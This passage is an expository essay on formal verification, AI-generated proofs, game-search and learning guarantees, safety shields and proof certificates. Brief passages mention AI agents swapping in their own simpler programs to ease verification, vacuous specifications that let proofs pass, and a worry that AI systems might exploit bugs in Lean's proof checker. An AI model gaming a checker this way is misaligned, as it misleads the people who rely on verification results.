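All these methods are sound if S covers everything the system can do, but S usually also covers things the system can't do. Omohundro illustrates this with x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic treats the two x's as unrelated, so it gives the range from 0 − 1 to 1 − 0, or [−1, 1]. Splitting the input into halves narrows this to [−0.5, 0.5], and further splitting narrows it more but takes more computation.

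The block of 1s has the same problem. The set S includes cases where the machine is in state B with its head on the 0 just to the right of the block. This never happens, but we can't prove that from S. We need a smaller set, in which the head may go beyond the right end only in state A and beyond the left end only in state B, and the all-0 tape occurs only in state A. Checking the four rules again shows that this set is also an invariant.

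No method can find a good enough set for every program that never reaches its bad state. Suppose a search program could, and that it also produced a computer-checkable proof that the set meets the three conditions. We could then run the search and the program side by side until either the program reached the bad state or the search found a set and its proof. This would always tell us whether the program reaches the bad state. If we count stopping as the bad state, we would have solved the halting problem, which is impossible.

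More ingenuity would not help, because a computer could in principle try every possible description and proof in turn. So in any formal language for invariants and proofs, some safe programs have no provable invariant.

### Writing programs so that they can be proved

The usual reply is that nobody needs to verify every program. Max Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that powerful AI should act only through hardware and software that come with proofs of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a broader plan with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a provable bound on the risk. When people raise the halting problem, Omohundro answers that "we are *designing* our systems so that they can be verified".

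This is a good answer to the theorems in the previous section, which concern a checker that has to judge whatever program it gets. A designer who can't prove that a program is safe can throw it away and write another.

How a program is written can greatly affect how hard it is to prove correct. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two programs that find the largest number in a list. One compares the first number with the largest of the rest, which it finds in the same way, so the proof can follow the same pattern, one number at a time. The other goes through the list and stores the largest number so far. It gives the same answers, but its proof needs an extra invariant that holds for any stored number, and nothing in the specification suggests it. When Li and colleagues had AI systems plan the program and its proof together, the share of tasks solved was 5 to 11 percentage points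 higher than with the better of two other approaches.

However, making a program easier to verify can also make it less efficient. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) found five cases in which an AI agent replaced a program that was hard to verify with a simpler one of its own, which was correct but less efficient. The agents proved all 250 required properties of their own programs, but only 201 when they had to use the originals.

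If a language contains only programs that always stop, and a computer can list them all, then the language is also missing some programs that always stop. The do-the-opposite trick from the halting proof constructs one. That program is artificial, though, so its absence may matter little in practice.

Programs that nobody designed for proof can sometimes be verified too. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small operating system kernel used for teaching, using AI agents to write the proofs. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million, or about 240 lines per line of code. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs. The proof implies that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages, but it doesn't guarantee that the system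 prints anything.

The programmers who wrote a kernel like this had reasons to think it would work, and such reasons are often informal invariants. The kernel is therefore far from an arbitrary program, which may be why the impossibility theorems cause so little trouble in practice.

### How much AI systems can prove

The main obstacle used to be the labour of writing proofs. AI models are well suited to this work because a checker can reject their mistakes. In *Loop Invariant Generation* (Bharti and Jalote, 2025), OpenAI models proposed loop invariants for 133 small C programs. An automatic solver tested each proposal and gave the model a counterexample when a proposal failed. This worked for all 133 programs, usually after one or two proposals, while the best earlier method had managed 107. Results depend heavily on the setup, though. In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond,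 Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025), models produced correct invariants at most 78% of the time and repaired incorrect ones at most 16% of the time.

Writing a whole program together with its proof is harder. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) tested nine models on thousands of such tasks. The best single model solved 67.5% of the tasks in Dafny and 30.9% in Verus, two systems that leave much of the proof to an automatic solver. In Lean, where the model has to write more of the proof itself, the best score was 17.9%.

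A year later, Serbanuta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 finished programs and specifications for 1,007 programming-contest problems and asked only for the proofs. It proved all 1,325 theorems in about 35 hours, at a typical cost of $1.20 each. The best earlier result on this benchmark was 13.95%, by an older model with a single attempt at each problem, whereas Opus 5.5 could revise its proofs up to 40 times. The researchers also ran the benchmark's original test on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, allowing ten attempts, and Opus 5.5 solved 49. They work for a company that verifies software for customers, so they have an interest in the results.

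Li and Wang (2026), in *AutoSpec*, tried the same model on 159 programs whose specifications often involve more advanced mathematics. It proved 89% of the smaller programs correct but only 50% of the larger ones. The largest tenth of its theorems accounted for almost half of the proof steps, and most of those theorems were about loops, recursion and invariants.

Large projects are harder because many proofs depend on the same invariants. GPT-5.5, the best system that Ye and colleagues tested, proved 87% of the individual properties but completed only 27 of 43 projects. The properties it failed to prove usually depended on a few invariants that it had not found.

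*SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) looked at this more directly by removing from verified projects the intermediate results their proofs relied on. With all of these removed, the newer GPT-6 Sol still proved 52 of 60 main results, mostly by its own routes. It failed mainly on the results that had the most supporting material.

A proof is also no help if the specification is wrong. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the answer be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 will pass. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show why counting verified programs can mislead. The researchers reran an earlier method for generating verified code, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But about 95% of the accepted programs did not state what the result should be, so Dafny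 had checked little more than that they would finish without certain kinds of error. The researchers' own method requires a specification of the result, yet 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how much a good specification helps an AI model solve software problems. They wrote and checked a formal specification for each of 500 real problems reported in Python projects. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85% of the problems unaided and 95% when given the correct specification. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than unaided, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Most of the others covered only part of the required behaviour.

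## Guarantees for search procedures and learning algorithms

Many of the programs in the previous section did jobs that their programmers could have done by hand, such as reversing the digits of a number. Programs that play chess or learn from data are harder to predict, and their programmers usually can't tell what they will choose next. Even so, there are proofs about what such programs achieve that hold whatever the programs choose.

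### Skipping moves without changing the answer

*Minimax* is the basic search method for two-player games without chance or hidden information. It scores every finished game from your point of view and works backwards. The value of an unfinished position is the highest value among the positions that can follow it if you move next, and the lowest if your opponent does.

Suppose you can play A, B or C, your opponent then picks one of three replies, and the game ends with one of these scores:

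```
after A:   3   5   8
after B:   2   9   7
after C:   6   4   7
```

Your opponent would limit you to 3 after A, 2 after B and 4 after C. C is therefore your best move, and the value of the game is 4.

*Alpha-beta pruning*, which dates from the late 1950s, finds the same value without looking at every ending. Once the search has finished with A, you are sure of at least 3. The first reply to B scores 2, so B is worth at most 2, and the search can skip the other two replies. It looks at seven of the nine endings. If it had started with C, it would have looked at only five, because the first replies to A and B both score less than 4. The savings grow with depth. With eight moves in every position and a search ten turns deep, full minimax visits about a billion endings, while alpha-beta visits tens of thousands in the best case.

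To prove that skipping never changes the answer, we need a claim about the smaller searches inside the main one. Each of them has a window (a, b), where a is what you can already get elsewhere and b is what your opponent can already hold you to. In 1975 Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore stated how the result r of such a search relates to the true value v:

- If v is at most a, then r is at most a.
- If v lies strictly between a and b, then r equals v.
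- If v is at least b, then r is at least b.

The proof starts from finished games, where the search returns the true value. Now take a position where you move, and assume that the claim holds for every position you can move to. The search keeps a number m, which starts at a. It searches each move with the window (m, b), raises m to the result if the result is higher, and stops once m reaches b. The loop invariant is that, as long as m is below b, it equals the largest of a and the true values of the moves searched so far. There are three cases to check:

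- A move worth m or less returns at most m, so nothing changes.
- A move worth something between m and b returns its exact value, which becomes the new m.
- A move worth b or more returns at least b, and the search stops. The skipped moves could only raise the true value, which is already at least b.

So the final m satisfies the claim. The argument for your opponent's turn is symmetric. The main search starts with a window from minus infinity to infinity, so its result is exact.

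*Alpha-Beta Pruning Verified* (Nipkow, 2024) proves several versions of the algorithm correct, with proofs checked by the proof assistant Isabelle. When every move turns out to be worth less than a, the version above returns a, while a variant called fail-soft returns the best value it found. Nipkow proved that the fail-soft result is always at least as close to the true value. He also suspected that a simpler-looking program in a much-cited paper by John Hughes did not prune enough, and Hughes confirmed this by testing it. A proof that the program returns the right value would not have exposed the problem, because a program that prunes nothing also returns the right value.

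Chess programs can't search to the end of the game, so they stop at some depth and estimate how good each position is. The theorem still applies, but it guarantees only that the search returns the exact minimax value of those estimates. Many programs also store results for positions they may reach again, a technique Nipkow's article does not cover. When searches have a depth limit, a stored value may come from a shallower search, so even defining a correct result takes some care.

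### A winning strategy that nobody knows

Sometimes we can prove who wins a game without searching. Hex is played on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Blue and Red take turns placing a stone on any empty cell, and the stones never move. Blue tries to connect the left and right sides, and Red the top and bottom.

A game of Hex can't end in a draw. If the red stones connected to the top edge of a full board also reach the bottom, Red has won. Otherwise, the blue stones along the border of this group form a chain from left to right, and Blue has won. Since the game is also finite, minimax evaluates the empty board as a win for one of the players, who must therefore have a winning strategy.

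John Nash showed around 1949 that it must be the first player. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could then steal it:

1. Place a stone anywhere, and from then on pretend it isn't there.
2. Answer each of the opponent's moves as the second player's strategy prescribes.
3. If the strategy calls for a cell that already holds the extra stone, place another stone anywhere and treat that one as the extra.

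In Hex, the second player has no winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if moving second. An extra stone never hurts its owner, so the first player would also win, which is impossible because both players can't win the same game. *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) explains that this argument relies on the two players having equivalent moves and on the extra stone being harmless. It fails for chess, where having to move can be a disadvantage.

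The proof holds for a board of any size, but it doesn't identify a good move beyond the smallest boards. Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza (2026), in *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards*, call it "as elegant as it is unsatisfying". On a 3 × 3 board, an explicit strategy is easy. Blue takes the centre. Two empty cells would each link it to the left side, and two others would each link it to the right. Whenever Red takes one cell of a pair, Blue takes the other. By 2013, computers had solved every opening on the 9 × 9 board, but only one on the 10 × 10 board.

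Stefan Reisch proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given Hex position is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Almost all experts believe that no fast method exists for PSPACE-complete problems. But Reisch's theorem is about positions in general, so it does not rule out a simple winning strategy from the empty board, which is only one position for each board size. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of the field, lists finding such a strategy as an open problem.

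Casco and colleagues proved that the first player on the 5 × 5 board can always win with a connecting chain of at most seven stones, and that no strategy guarantees a shorter one. They did this by hand, going through the possible opening moves by type, and confirmed a conjecture from 2004. On an infinitely long strip five cells wide, a chain of five is enough.

### Solving checkers

Nobody has found an argument like Nash's for checkers (also called draughts), so solving the game took a huge computation. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) showed that the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. The project started in 1989, stopped in 1996 because computers were not yet powerful enough, and resumed in 2001.

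Game researchers distinguish between knowing the result of a game, knowing a strategy that achieves it from the start, and knowing the result for every position. For large Hex boards, we know only the result. Schaeffer and colleagues found a checkers strategy that never loses with either colour, but they did not work out the result for every position.

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Researchers first worked backwards from the end of the game to compute the value of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. They then searched forwards from the start until the lines of play reached those positions. This forward search visited about 10^14 positions, or one in every five million.

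Such a small fraction was enough because a proof doesn't need the exact value of every position. To show that a player can avoid losing, we need only one adequate move at each of that player's turns, though we have to cover all the opponent's replies. For one of Black's opening moves, for example, the researchers proved that one of White's seven replies leads to a draw and that the other six give Black at least a draw. They didn't need to determine whether any of those six would lose for White, since White could choose the draw instead. By similar reasoning, the proof needed only 19 of the roughly 300 ways to play the first three moves.

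No proof assistant checked this result. The researchers relied on consistency checks, and others independently recomputed some parts. The researchers also argued that a single wrong value 40 moves from the start would almost certainly not change the outcome. This argument applies better to random faults, such as a corrupted file, than to a programming error that affects many positions in the same way. The stored part of the proof has only about ten million positions. For lines that go beyond them, the program has to search again, which takes about two minutes.

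### Learning from advice when anything can happen

Unlike a program that plays a game with fixed rules, a learning program may face data that follow no known rule. For example, you might have to choose one of ten weather forecasters to follow each day. At the end of the day you see how badly each of them did, as a *loss* between 0 and 1. You can limit your *regret*, which is your total loss minus that of the forecaster with the lowest total loss. You can't guarantee that your total loss will be small, because all ten forecasters may be bad.

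Any rule that picks one of ten forecasters each day without using chance can fail badly. An opponent who knows the rule can give a loss of 1 to the forecaster it will pick and 0 to the other nine. After 10,000 days, the rule has lost 10,000 points. The ten forecasters' losses also total 10,000, so the best of them has lost at most 1,000. The opponent uses the same trick as the program that does the opposite of what its predictor predicts.

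The *Hedge* algorithm avoids this by choosing an expert at random. It gives each expert a weight of e^(−ηL), where L is the expert's total loss so far and η is a small positive number called the learning rate. The probability of choosing an expert is proportional to its weight. The opponent may know these probabilities but has to fix the losses before the draw.

Seldin (2025) gives the standard analysis of Hedge in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. Let W be the sum of the weights, which starts at N when there are N experts.

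1. In each round, an expert with loss ℓ has its weight multiplied by e^(−ηℓ). The sum W therefore shrinks by the average of these factors, where each expert counts according to its probability.
2. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, implies that this average is at most e^(−ηh + η²/8), where h is Hedge's expected loss in that round.
3. After T rounds, then, W is at most N e^(−ηH + η²T/8), where H is Hedge's expected total loss.
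4. W is also at least the weight of the best expert alone, which is e^(−ηB) if that expert's total loss is B.
5. Putting the two together and taking logarithms gives

H − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound is then

H − B ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

The inequality in step 3 is another invariant, and it holds whatever the losses are.

For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 107, or 0.011 per round. The learning rate is about 0.043, so losing a full point in a round reduces an expert's weight by only about 4%. The bound grows slowly with the number of experts, reaching only 263 for a million. If the number of rounds isn't known in advance, a version whose learning rate falls over time has the weaker bound √(T ln N), or about 152 for ten experts.

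No algorithm can guarantee much less. If fair coin flips decide every loss, every algorithm has an expected loss of T/2 after T rounds. But when N and T are large, the best of N experts will, by luck, have lost about √((T/2) ln N) less than that.

The analysis assumes that you see how every expert did, but a doctor learns the result only of the treatment the patient received. In that case Hedge can use estimates that divide the observed loss by the probability of having made that choice and count the other losses as zero. These estimates are right on average but vary more, and the bound becomes √(2TN ln N), or about 679 in the example. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) notes that the analysis extends to losses between 0 and some larger number. If the largest possible loss in a round is 1,000 instead of 1, the best bound is also 1,000 times larger.

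### Guarantees that need the future to resemble the past

In most machine learning, a program picks the prediction rule that did best on a set of examples, then uses it on new cases. The usual guarantee assumes that the examples and the new cases are independent draws from the same source.

Take a single rule whose true error rate is p, and test it on n examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured error rate is too low by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). If the program chooses among M rules, the chance that at least one of them looks this much too good is at most M times as large. Setting this chance equal to a small number δ gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the M rules satisfies

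true error ≤ measured error + √(ln(M/δ) / 2n).

With ten rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 1%, the last term is about 0.019, close to Hedge's 0.011 per round. The statistical bound limits how often the chosen rule will be wrong on new cases. If its measured error is 3%, its true error is very probably below 5%. The Hedge bound, by contrast, only limits how much worse the learner does than the best expert. If every expert is wrong half the time, Hedge may be wrong 51% of the time and still satisfy the bound.

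The statistical bound can fail when the data change. Seldin gives the example of a program that predicts congestion in a network. If operators use its predictions to reroute traffic, the predictions stop being true, and the old data are no longer a good guide to the new situation.

Hedge's bound still holds in this case, since it applies to any sequence of losses, but it is harder to interpret. It compares the learner with an expert on the losses that actually occurred. Following that expert from the start might have changed the traffic, and with it the losses. Low regret therefore doesn't show that following the best expert throughout would have given nearly the same result.

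The statistical bound is also uninformative when M is too large. A neural network with a billion 32-bit parameters has 2^(32 billion) possible settings. If M counts all of these, the last term falls below 1 only with more than 11 billion examples, so bounds for trained networks need other methods.

### Blocking unsafe actions

A bound on average loss is not enough when a single mistake can wreck a machine. This is a particular problem in *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns by trying actions and collecting rewards, because it may have to take a dangerous action to learn that it is dangerous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed putting a small component, a *shield*, between the learner and the world to let safe actions through and block the others. This works even if the learner is a neural network that nobody understands.

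One example is a tank that holds up to 100 litres of hot water. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The learner has to save energy without being told how energy use depends on the water level.

The shield must account for how much the water level can change before the valve may switch again. Opening the valve can add 6 litres, so the shield prevents the learner from opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Closing it can lower the level by 3 litres, so when the water is low the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

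A computer can work out these limits from the safety rules and an abstraction of the tank, meaning a simpler description that covers everything the tank might do. It treats the problem as a game between the controller and the tank:

1. Start with all the states that break no rule.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead outside the remaining set, depending on what the tank does.
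3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

In every state in the final set, W, at least one action is certain to keep the system in W. The shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to do this, so W is an invariant for every learner. The water tank game has 602 states, and the computer found the shield in less than a second.

Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that the shield blocks no more actions than necessary. For every blocked action, at least one environment that fits the abstraction is one where the action could lead to a violation that no later choice is certain to prevent. The action may be safe in the real environment, but the abstraction doesn't contain enough information to establish that.

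In their experiments, a simulated car driven by a neural network never hit a wall when it had a shield, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded car also learned faster, as did the shielded water tank controller. Heavy penalties for unsafe actions were not a good substitute for a shield. In a test where a robot moved around a grid with walls and bombs, the learner with large penalties and no shield never reached the highest reward. A shield that replaces unsafe actions has to stay on after training, since the learner may still choose them.

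The main drawback is that somebody has to supply the abstraction. If the inflow could reach 3 litres a second, the limit of 93 litres would be too high and the proof would no longer apply to the tank. Newer work tries to relax this requirement. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) leaves unknown quantities as parameters in the proof, so the shield can allow more actions as the system learns their values. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the system learns a model of its environment from experience, and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) aims to limit the probability of a violation rather than rule violations out. A shield built on a learned model is only as reliable as that model, so it again depends on the assumption that the future will resemble the past.

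### Effects that nobody put in the theorem

In one experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues used the video game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine rescues divers and avoids or destroys enemies. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The shielded learner never broke either rule, but it scored no better than an unshielded one. Neither rule covered enemies, so the submarine could still be sunk.

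The other guarantees also cover only what the score measures. Alpha-beta finds the value of a game, and it treats two moves with the same value as equally good even if one has an effect that the score leaves out. Suppose a news site uses Hedge to choose among ten ways of recommending articles, and counts a loss of 1 whenever a reader doesn't click. The bound of 107 more lost clicks than the best of the ten, over 10,000 recommendations, still holds if the most clickable articles are false.

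Adding the missing effect to the score or the list of rules may be possible, but it requires a way to model or measure that effect. A shield against enemy submarines would need an abstraction of how they move, and a loss that penalizes false articles would need someone to check which articles are false.

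## The view that answers should be checked, whatever produced them

The guarantees for alpha-beta pruning and Hedge hold only if the program follows the rules in the theorem. Someone who gets an answer from another person's computer often can't tell whether the program followed those rules, but they may be able to check the answer. If a program reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, one multiplication is enough to check it, whether the program searched for the factors, guessed them or looked them up.

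On this view, nobody needs to understand how a program works as long as each answer comes with a *certificate*, data that lets a checker confirm the answer. If the checker is sound, the worst that a program full of bugs or a dishonest owner can do is fail to supply a certificate.

"Without simulating" has a narrower meaning here than in the earlier sections. Someone usually runs the whole computation, and only the checker avoids running it, so a certificate of this kind doesn't reveal the output any sooner. However, someone may find a certificate for a property by reasoning about a program that nobody has run.

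### Proofs that no solution exists

A *SAT solver* takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and looks for values that satisfy all of them. If it finds some, anyone can check them. If it reports that there are none, it needs to supply a proof. Take these four conditions:

```
a or b
a or not b
not a or c
not a or not c
```

The proof has two lines, "a" and "contradiction". The first line holds because if a were false, the first condition would make b true and the second would make b false. The second line holds because, with a true, the third condition makes c true and the fourth makes c false. A checker handles every line of a longer proof in the same way, by supposing that the line is false and following the forced values until two of them contradict each other. The common proof format DRAT also allows some lines that don't follow from the earlier ones but can't turn a solvable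 list of conditions into an unsolvable one.

Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used this method in 2016 on a problem about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c². They asked whether someone could colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no triple is all one colour. They found that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are 2^7825 ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, so nobody could try them all. The solver took about two days on 800 processor cores, and its proof filled almost 200 terabytes. The researchers checked the proof and published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone could rebuild it.

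Checking a proof like this can take about as much computing as the search did. But a checker is much simpler than a solver, so it is easier to get right. Another group later confirmed the result with a checker it had proved correct in Coq.

Certificates can also be too long to write down. In 1985 Armin Haken showed that in resolution, a basic proof system, the shortest proof that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes with one pigeon per hole grows exponentially with n. Systems that can introduce new variables, such as DRAT, have short proofs of the same fact. But nobody knows of a system with short proofs for every unsolvable list, and most experts believe none exists.

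### Programs that carry a proof

George Necula and Peter Lee applied the idea to software in 1996, under the name *proof-carrying code*. They wanted an operating system to run small programs from strangers at full speed. Their examples were packet filters, programs that select the network messages an application receives. A faulty filter inside the operating system could overwrite anything in memory.

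In their scheme, the operating system publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a filter may read only the message and write only to its own scratch space. The filter's author attaches a proof that the filter obeys the policy. The operating system works out from the filter's code exactly what must be proved, then checks that the attached proof establishes it. This took 1 to 3 milliseconds and was done once for each filter, which then ran without further safety checks.

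The proof is about the code itself, so it doesn't matter who wrote the code. If someone alters the filter on the way, either the proof no longer matches and the operating system refuses to run the filter, or the proof still matches and the altered filter is safe too.

This certificate covers every run of the filter, and neither side has to run it to be sure. If the code has loops, the author also has to do the hard part, which is supplying the loop invariants.

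### Checking a long sum with a few random numbers

A prover could certify the output of a long run by sending the complete record, but checking the record takes as long as the run. The checker can verify the output much faster by asking the prover randomly chosen questions.

Suppose someone has to add up a formula over every combination of 0s and 1s. With 40 variables there are about a trillion terms. A formula with two variables is enough to show the method:

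g(x, y) = x + y + 3xy.

Its four values are 0, 1, 1 and 5, so the total is 7. The two sides agree to do all arithmetic modulo a prime, here 101.

1. The prover claims that the total is 7. He also sends the formula 5x + 1, which is the sum of g(x, 0) and g(x, 1).
2. The checker puts x = 0 and x = 1 into this formula and gets 1 and 6, which add up to 7 as they should. She then picks a random x, say 10, for which the formula gives 51.
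3. The prover sends 31y + 10, which is g(10, y). The checker puts in y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 10 and 41, which add up to 51.
4. She picks a random y, say 20. The formula gives 630, which is 24 modulo 101. She works out g(10, 20) herself and also gets 24, so she accepts.

A cheat who claims a total of 8 can't send 5x + 1 in the first step, because its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 7. He has to send a different straight-line formula, which agrees with the true one for at most one of the 101 possible values of x. Unless the checker happens to pick that value, he has to defend another false number in the next round. If he is still defending a false number at the end, the checker catches him by computing the true value herself. His chance of success is at most 2 in 101, and a larger prime makes it negligible.

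With 40 variables, the checker reads 40 short formulas and evaluates g once, while the prover still has to add up a trillion terms. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan invented this *sumcheck protocol* around 1990. Adi Shamir soon used it to show that a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a fast checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. One such problem is deciding who wins from a given position in Hex, where the full game tree is far too large to check.

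Real provers have limited computing power. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed a version for them in which the checker's work grows roughly with the length of the input plus the number of steps that have to happen one after another. This saves the checker a lot of work when most of the computation can happen in parallel, but none on repeated squaring.

*Succinct* proofs avoid that problem by relying on cryptography. In a design by Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali from the early 1990s, the prover encodes the record of the run so that any mistake spreads through most of it. The prover then commits to the encoded record and reveals a few places in it. A scrambling function called a hash determines which places, so the prover can't choose them. In a widely used later scheme by Jens Groth, a proof takes up about 200 bytes and a checker needs only milliseconds, however long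 the run was.

Making such a proof has typically taken the prover thousands of times as much computation as running the program, or more. The guarantee is also weaker than that of an ordinary proof, because convincing proofs of false claims exist and the checker relies on nobody being able to find one. In Groth's scheme, whoever sets up the system could forge proofs if they kept a secret number that they are supposed to destroy.

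### A certificate for repeated squaring

In 2019, Benjamin Wesolowski published a particularly short certificate for repeated squaring. In the example with N = 77 and a starting value of 2, the prover claims that ten squarings give 16, meaning that 2^1024 = 16 modulo 77.

1. After hearing the claim, the checker picks a random prime, say 7.
2. The prover divides the exponent by it: 1,024 = 7 × 146 + 2. He sends 2^146 modulo 77, which is 53.
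3. The checker works out the remainder, 2, for herself. She then confirms that 53^7 × 2^2 = 16 modulo 77.

If the prover is honest, the check always succeeds, because (2^146)^7 × 2^2 is 2^(7 × 146 + 2), or 2^1024.

With ten squarings, the checker saves no work. For a puzzle like Rivest's, with 80 trillion squarings, the exponent 2^(80 trillion) is far too long to write down, but finding its remainder takes only about 46 squarings of much smaller numbers. The final check takes several hundred multiplications modulo N. For an N of 2,048 binary digits, the certificate is one 256-byte number, compared with about ten kilobytes in Pietrzak's scheme. The prover does extra work to compute it, but less than the squarings took.

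The prime has to be unpredictable. A prover who knows in advance that it will be 7 can claim the answer is 4 and send the number 1. The check succeeds because 1^7 × 2^2 = 4. In practice the checker picks from a huge number of primes, most of them about 80 digits long, or a hash of the claim determines the prime. Either way, the prover has to commit to an answer before learning the prime.

Even a random prime gives no security when N is 77. Suppose the prover has claimed 4 and the checker then picks 13. Dividing 1,024 by 13 leaves a remainder of 10, so the prover needs a number whose 13th power, times 2^10, is 4 modulo 77. Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can work out that the powers of 2 modulo 77 repeat every 30 steps, and use this to find that 16 works. Nobody has found a way to do this for a large N whose factors the prover doesn't know. The security of the certificate therefore depends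 on a conjecture, and whoever chose the factors of N can forge a certificate.

The method can't catch one false answer. A prover who changes the sign of both numbers, claiming −16 (61 modulo 77) and sending −53 (24 modulo 77), will pass. Wesolowski's scheme therefore treats a number and its negative as the same answer.

### Certificates for learned models

If someone sells you a prediction rule, you can estimate its error rate by testing it on fresh examples, but it is harder to tell whether a much better rule was available. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff studied this problem in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021).

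Suppose a clinic diagnoses an illness whenever a blood reading is above some cutoff. A seller offers a cutoff that gets 12% of patients wrong and claims that no other cutoff does much better. Her evidence is that 10% of all patients are ill with a reading below 50, and another 10% are healthy with a reading above 60. A cutoff of 50 or more misses everyone in the first group, and a cutoff below 50 wrongly diagnoses everyone in the second. Every cutoff therefore gets at least 10% wrong, so the seller's is within two percentage points of the best. To check this, the clinic only has to estimate the three percentages from its own patients. It doesn't need to know how the seller found the cutoff.

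Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for a more complicated family of rules built from many cutoffs, checking a rule takes far fewer examples than learning one. They also found a family where checking takes almost as many examples as learning, so a prover is not always much help. The result is still about averages, so the clinic can't use it to tell whether a particular patient's diagnosis is right.

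A model can sometimes prove its individual answers. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Rothblum trained a small language model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and to prove each answer. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the proof is the equation 3 × 30 − 1 × 84 = 6. The checker confirms the equation and that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. The best version of the model proved about 96% of its answers. The other 4% lacked a valid proof, so a user would know not to rely on them.

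Most questions that people ask a language model have no proof like this, but a company can prove that a particular model produced a particular answer. The company first publishes a *commitment* to the model's weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them. With each answer it sends a succinct proof that the committed weights give that answer to the customer's question. The company then can't secretly switch to a cheaper model. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang produced such proofs for a model with 13 billion parameters. Each proof took up to 15 minutes to make and was smaller than 200 kilobytes.

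A proof of this kind shows which computation took place, but not whether the answer is good. If the committed model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the company can supply a valid proof that it did.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part ½. The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, which runs to about 17 million lines. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

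Eight days earlier, in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions for judging such a release. Does the formal statement match the one people care about? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Does it exploit a bug in the checker? The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four in the proof's favour.

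No program can settle the first question, because answering it requires comparing a formal statement with what people mean. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, which makes 0³ + 0³ = 0³ a counterexample. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because its formal statement takes a few lines and was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.

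Other statements are harder to check. In November 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions. OpenAI had released Lean code for 290 new theorems in October. Xena found that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

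The fourth question became more pressing in 2026, when AI models began finding bugs in Lean's *kernel*, the part that checks proofs. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he has not seen an AI system try this unless asked to. Even so, he supervised Claude in building a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

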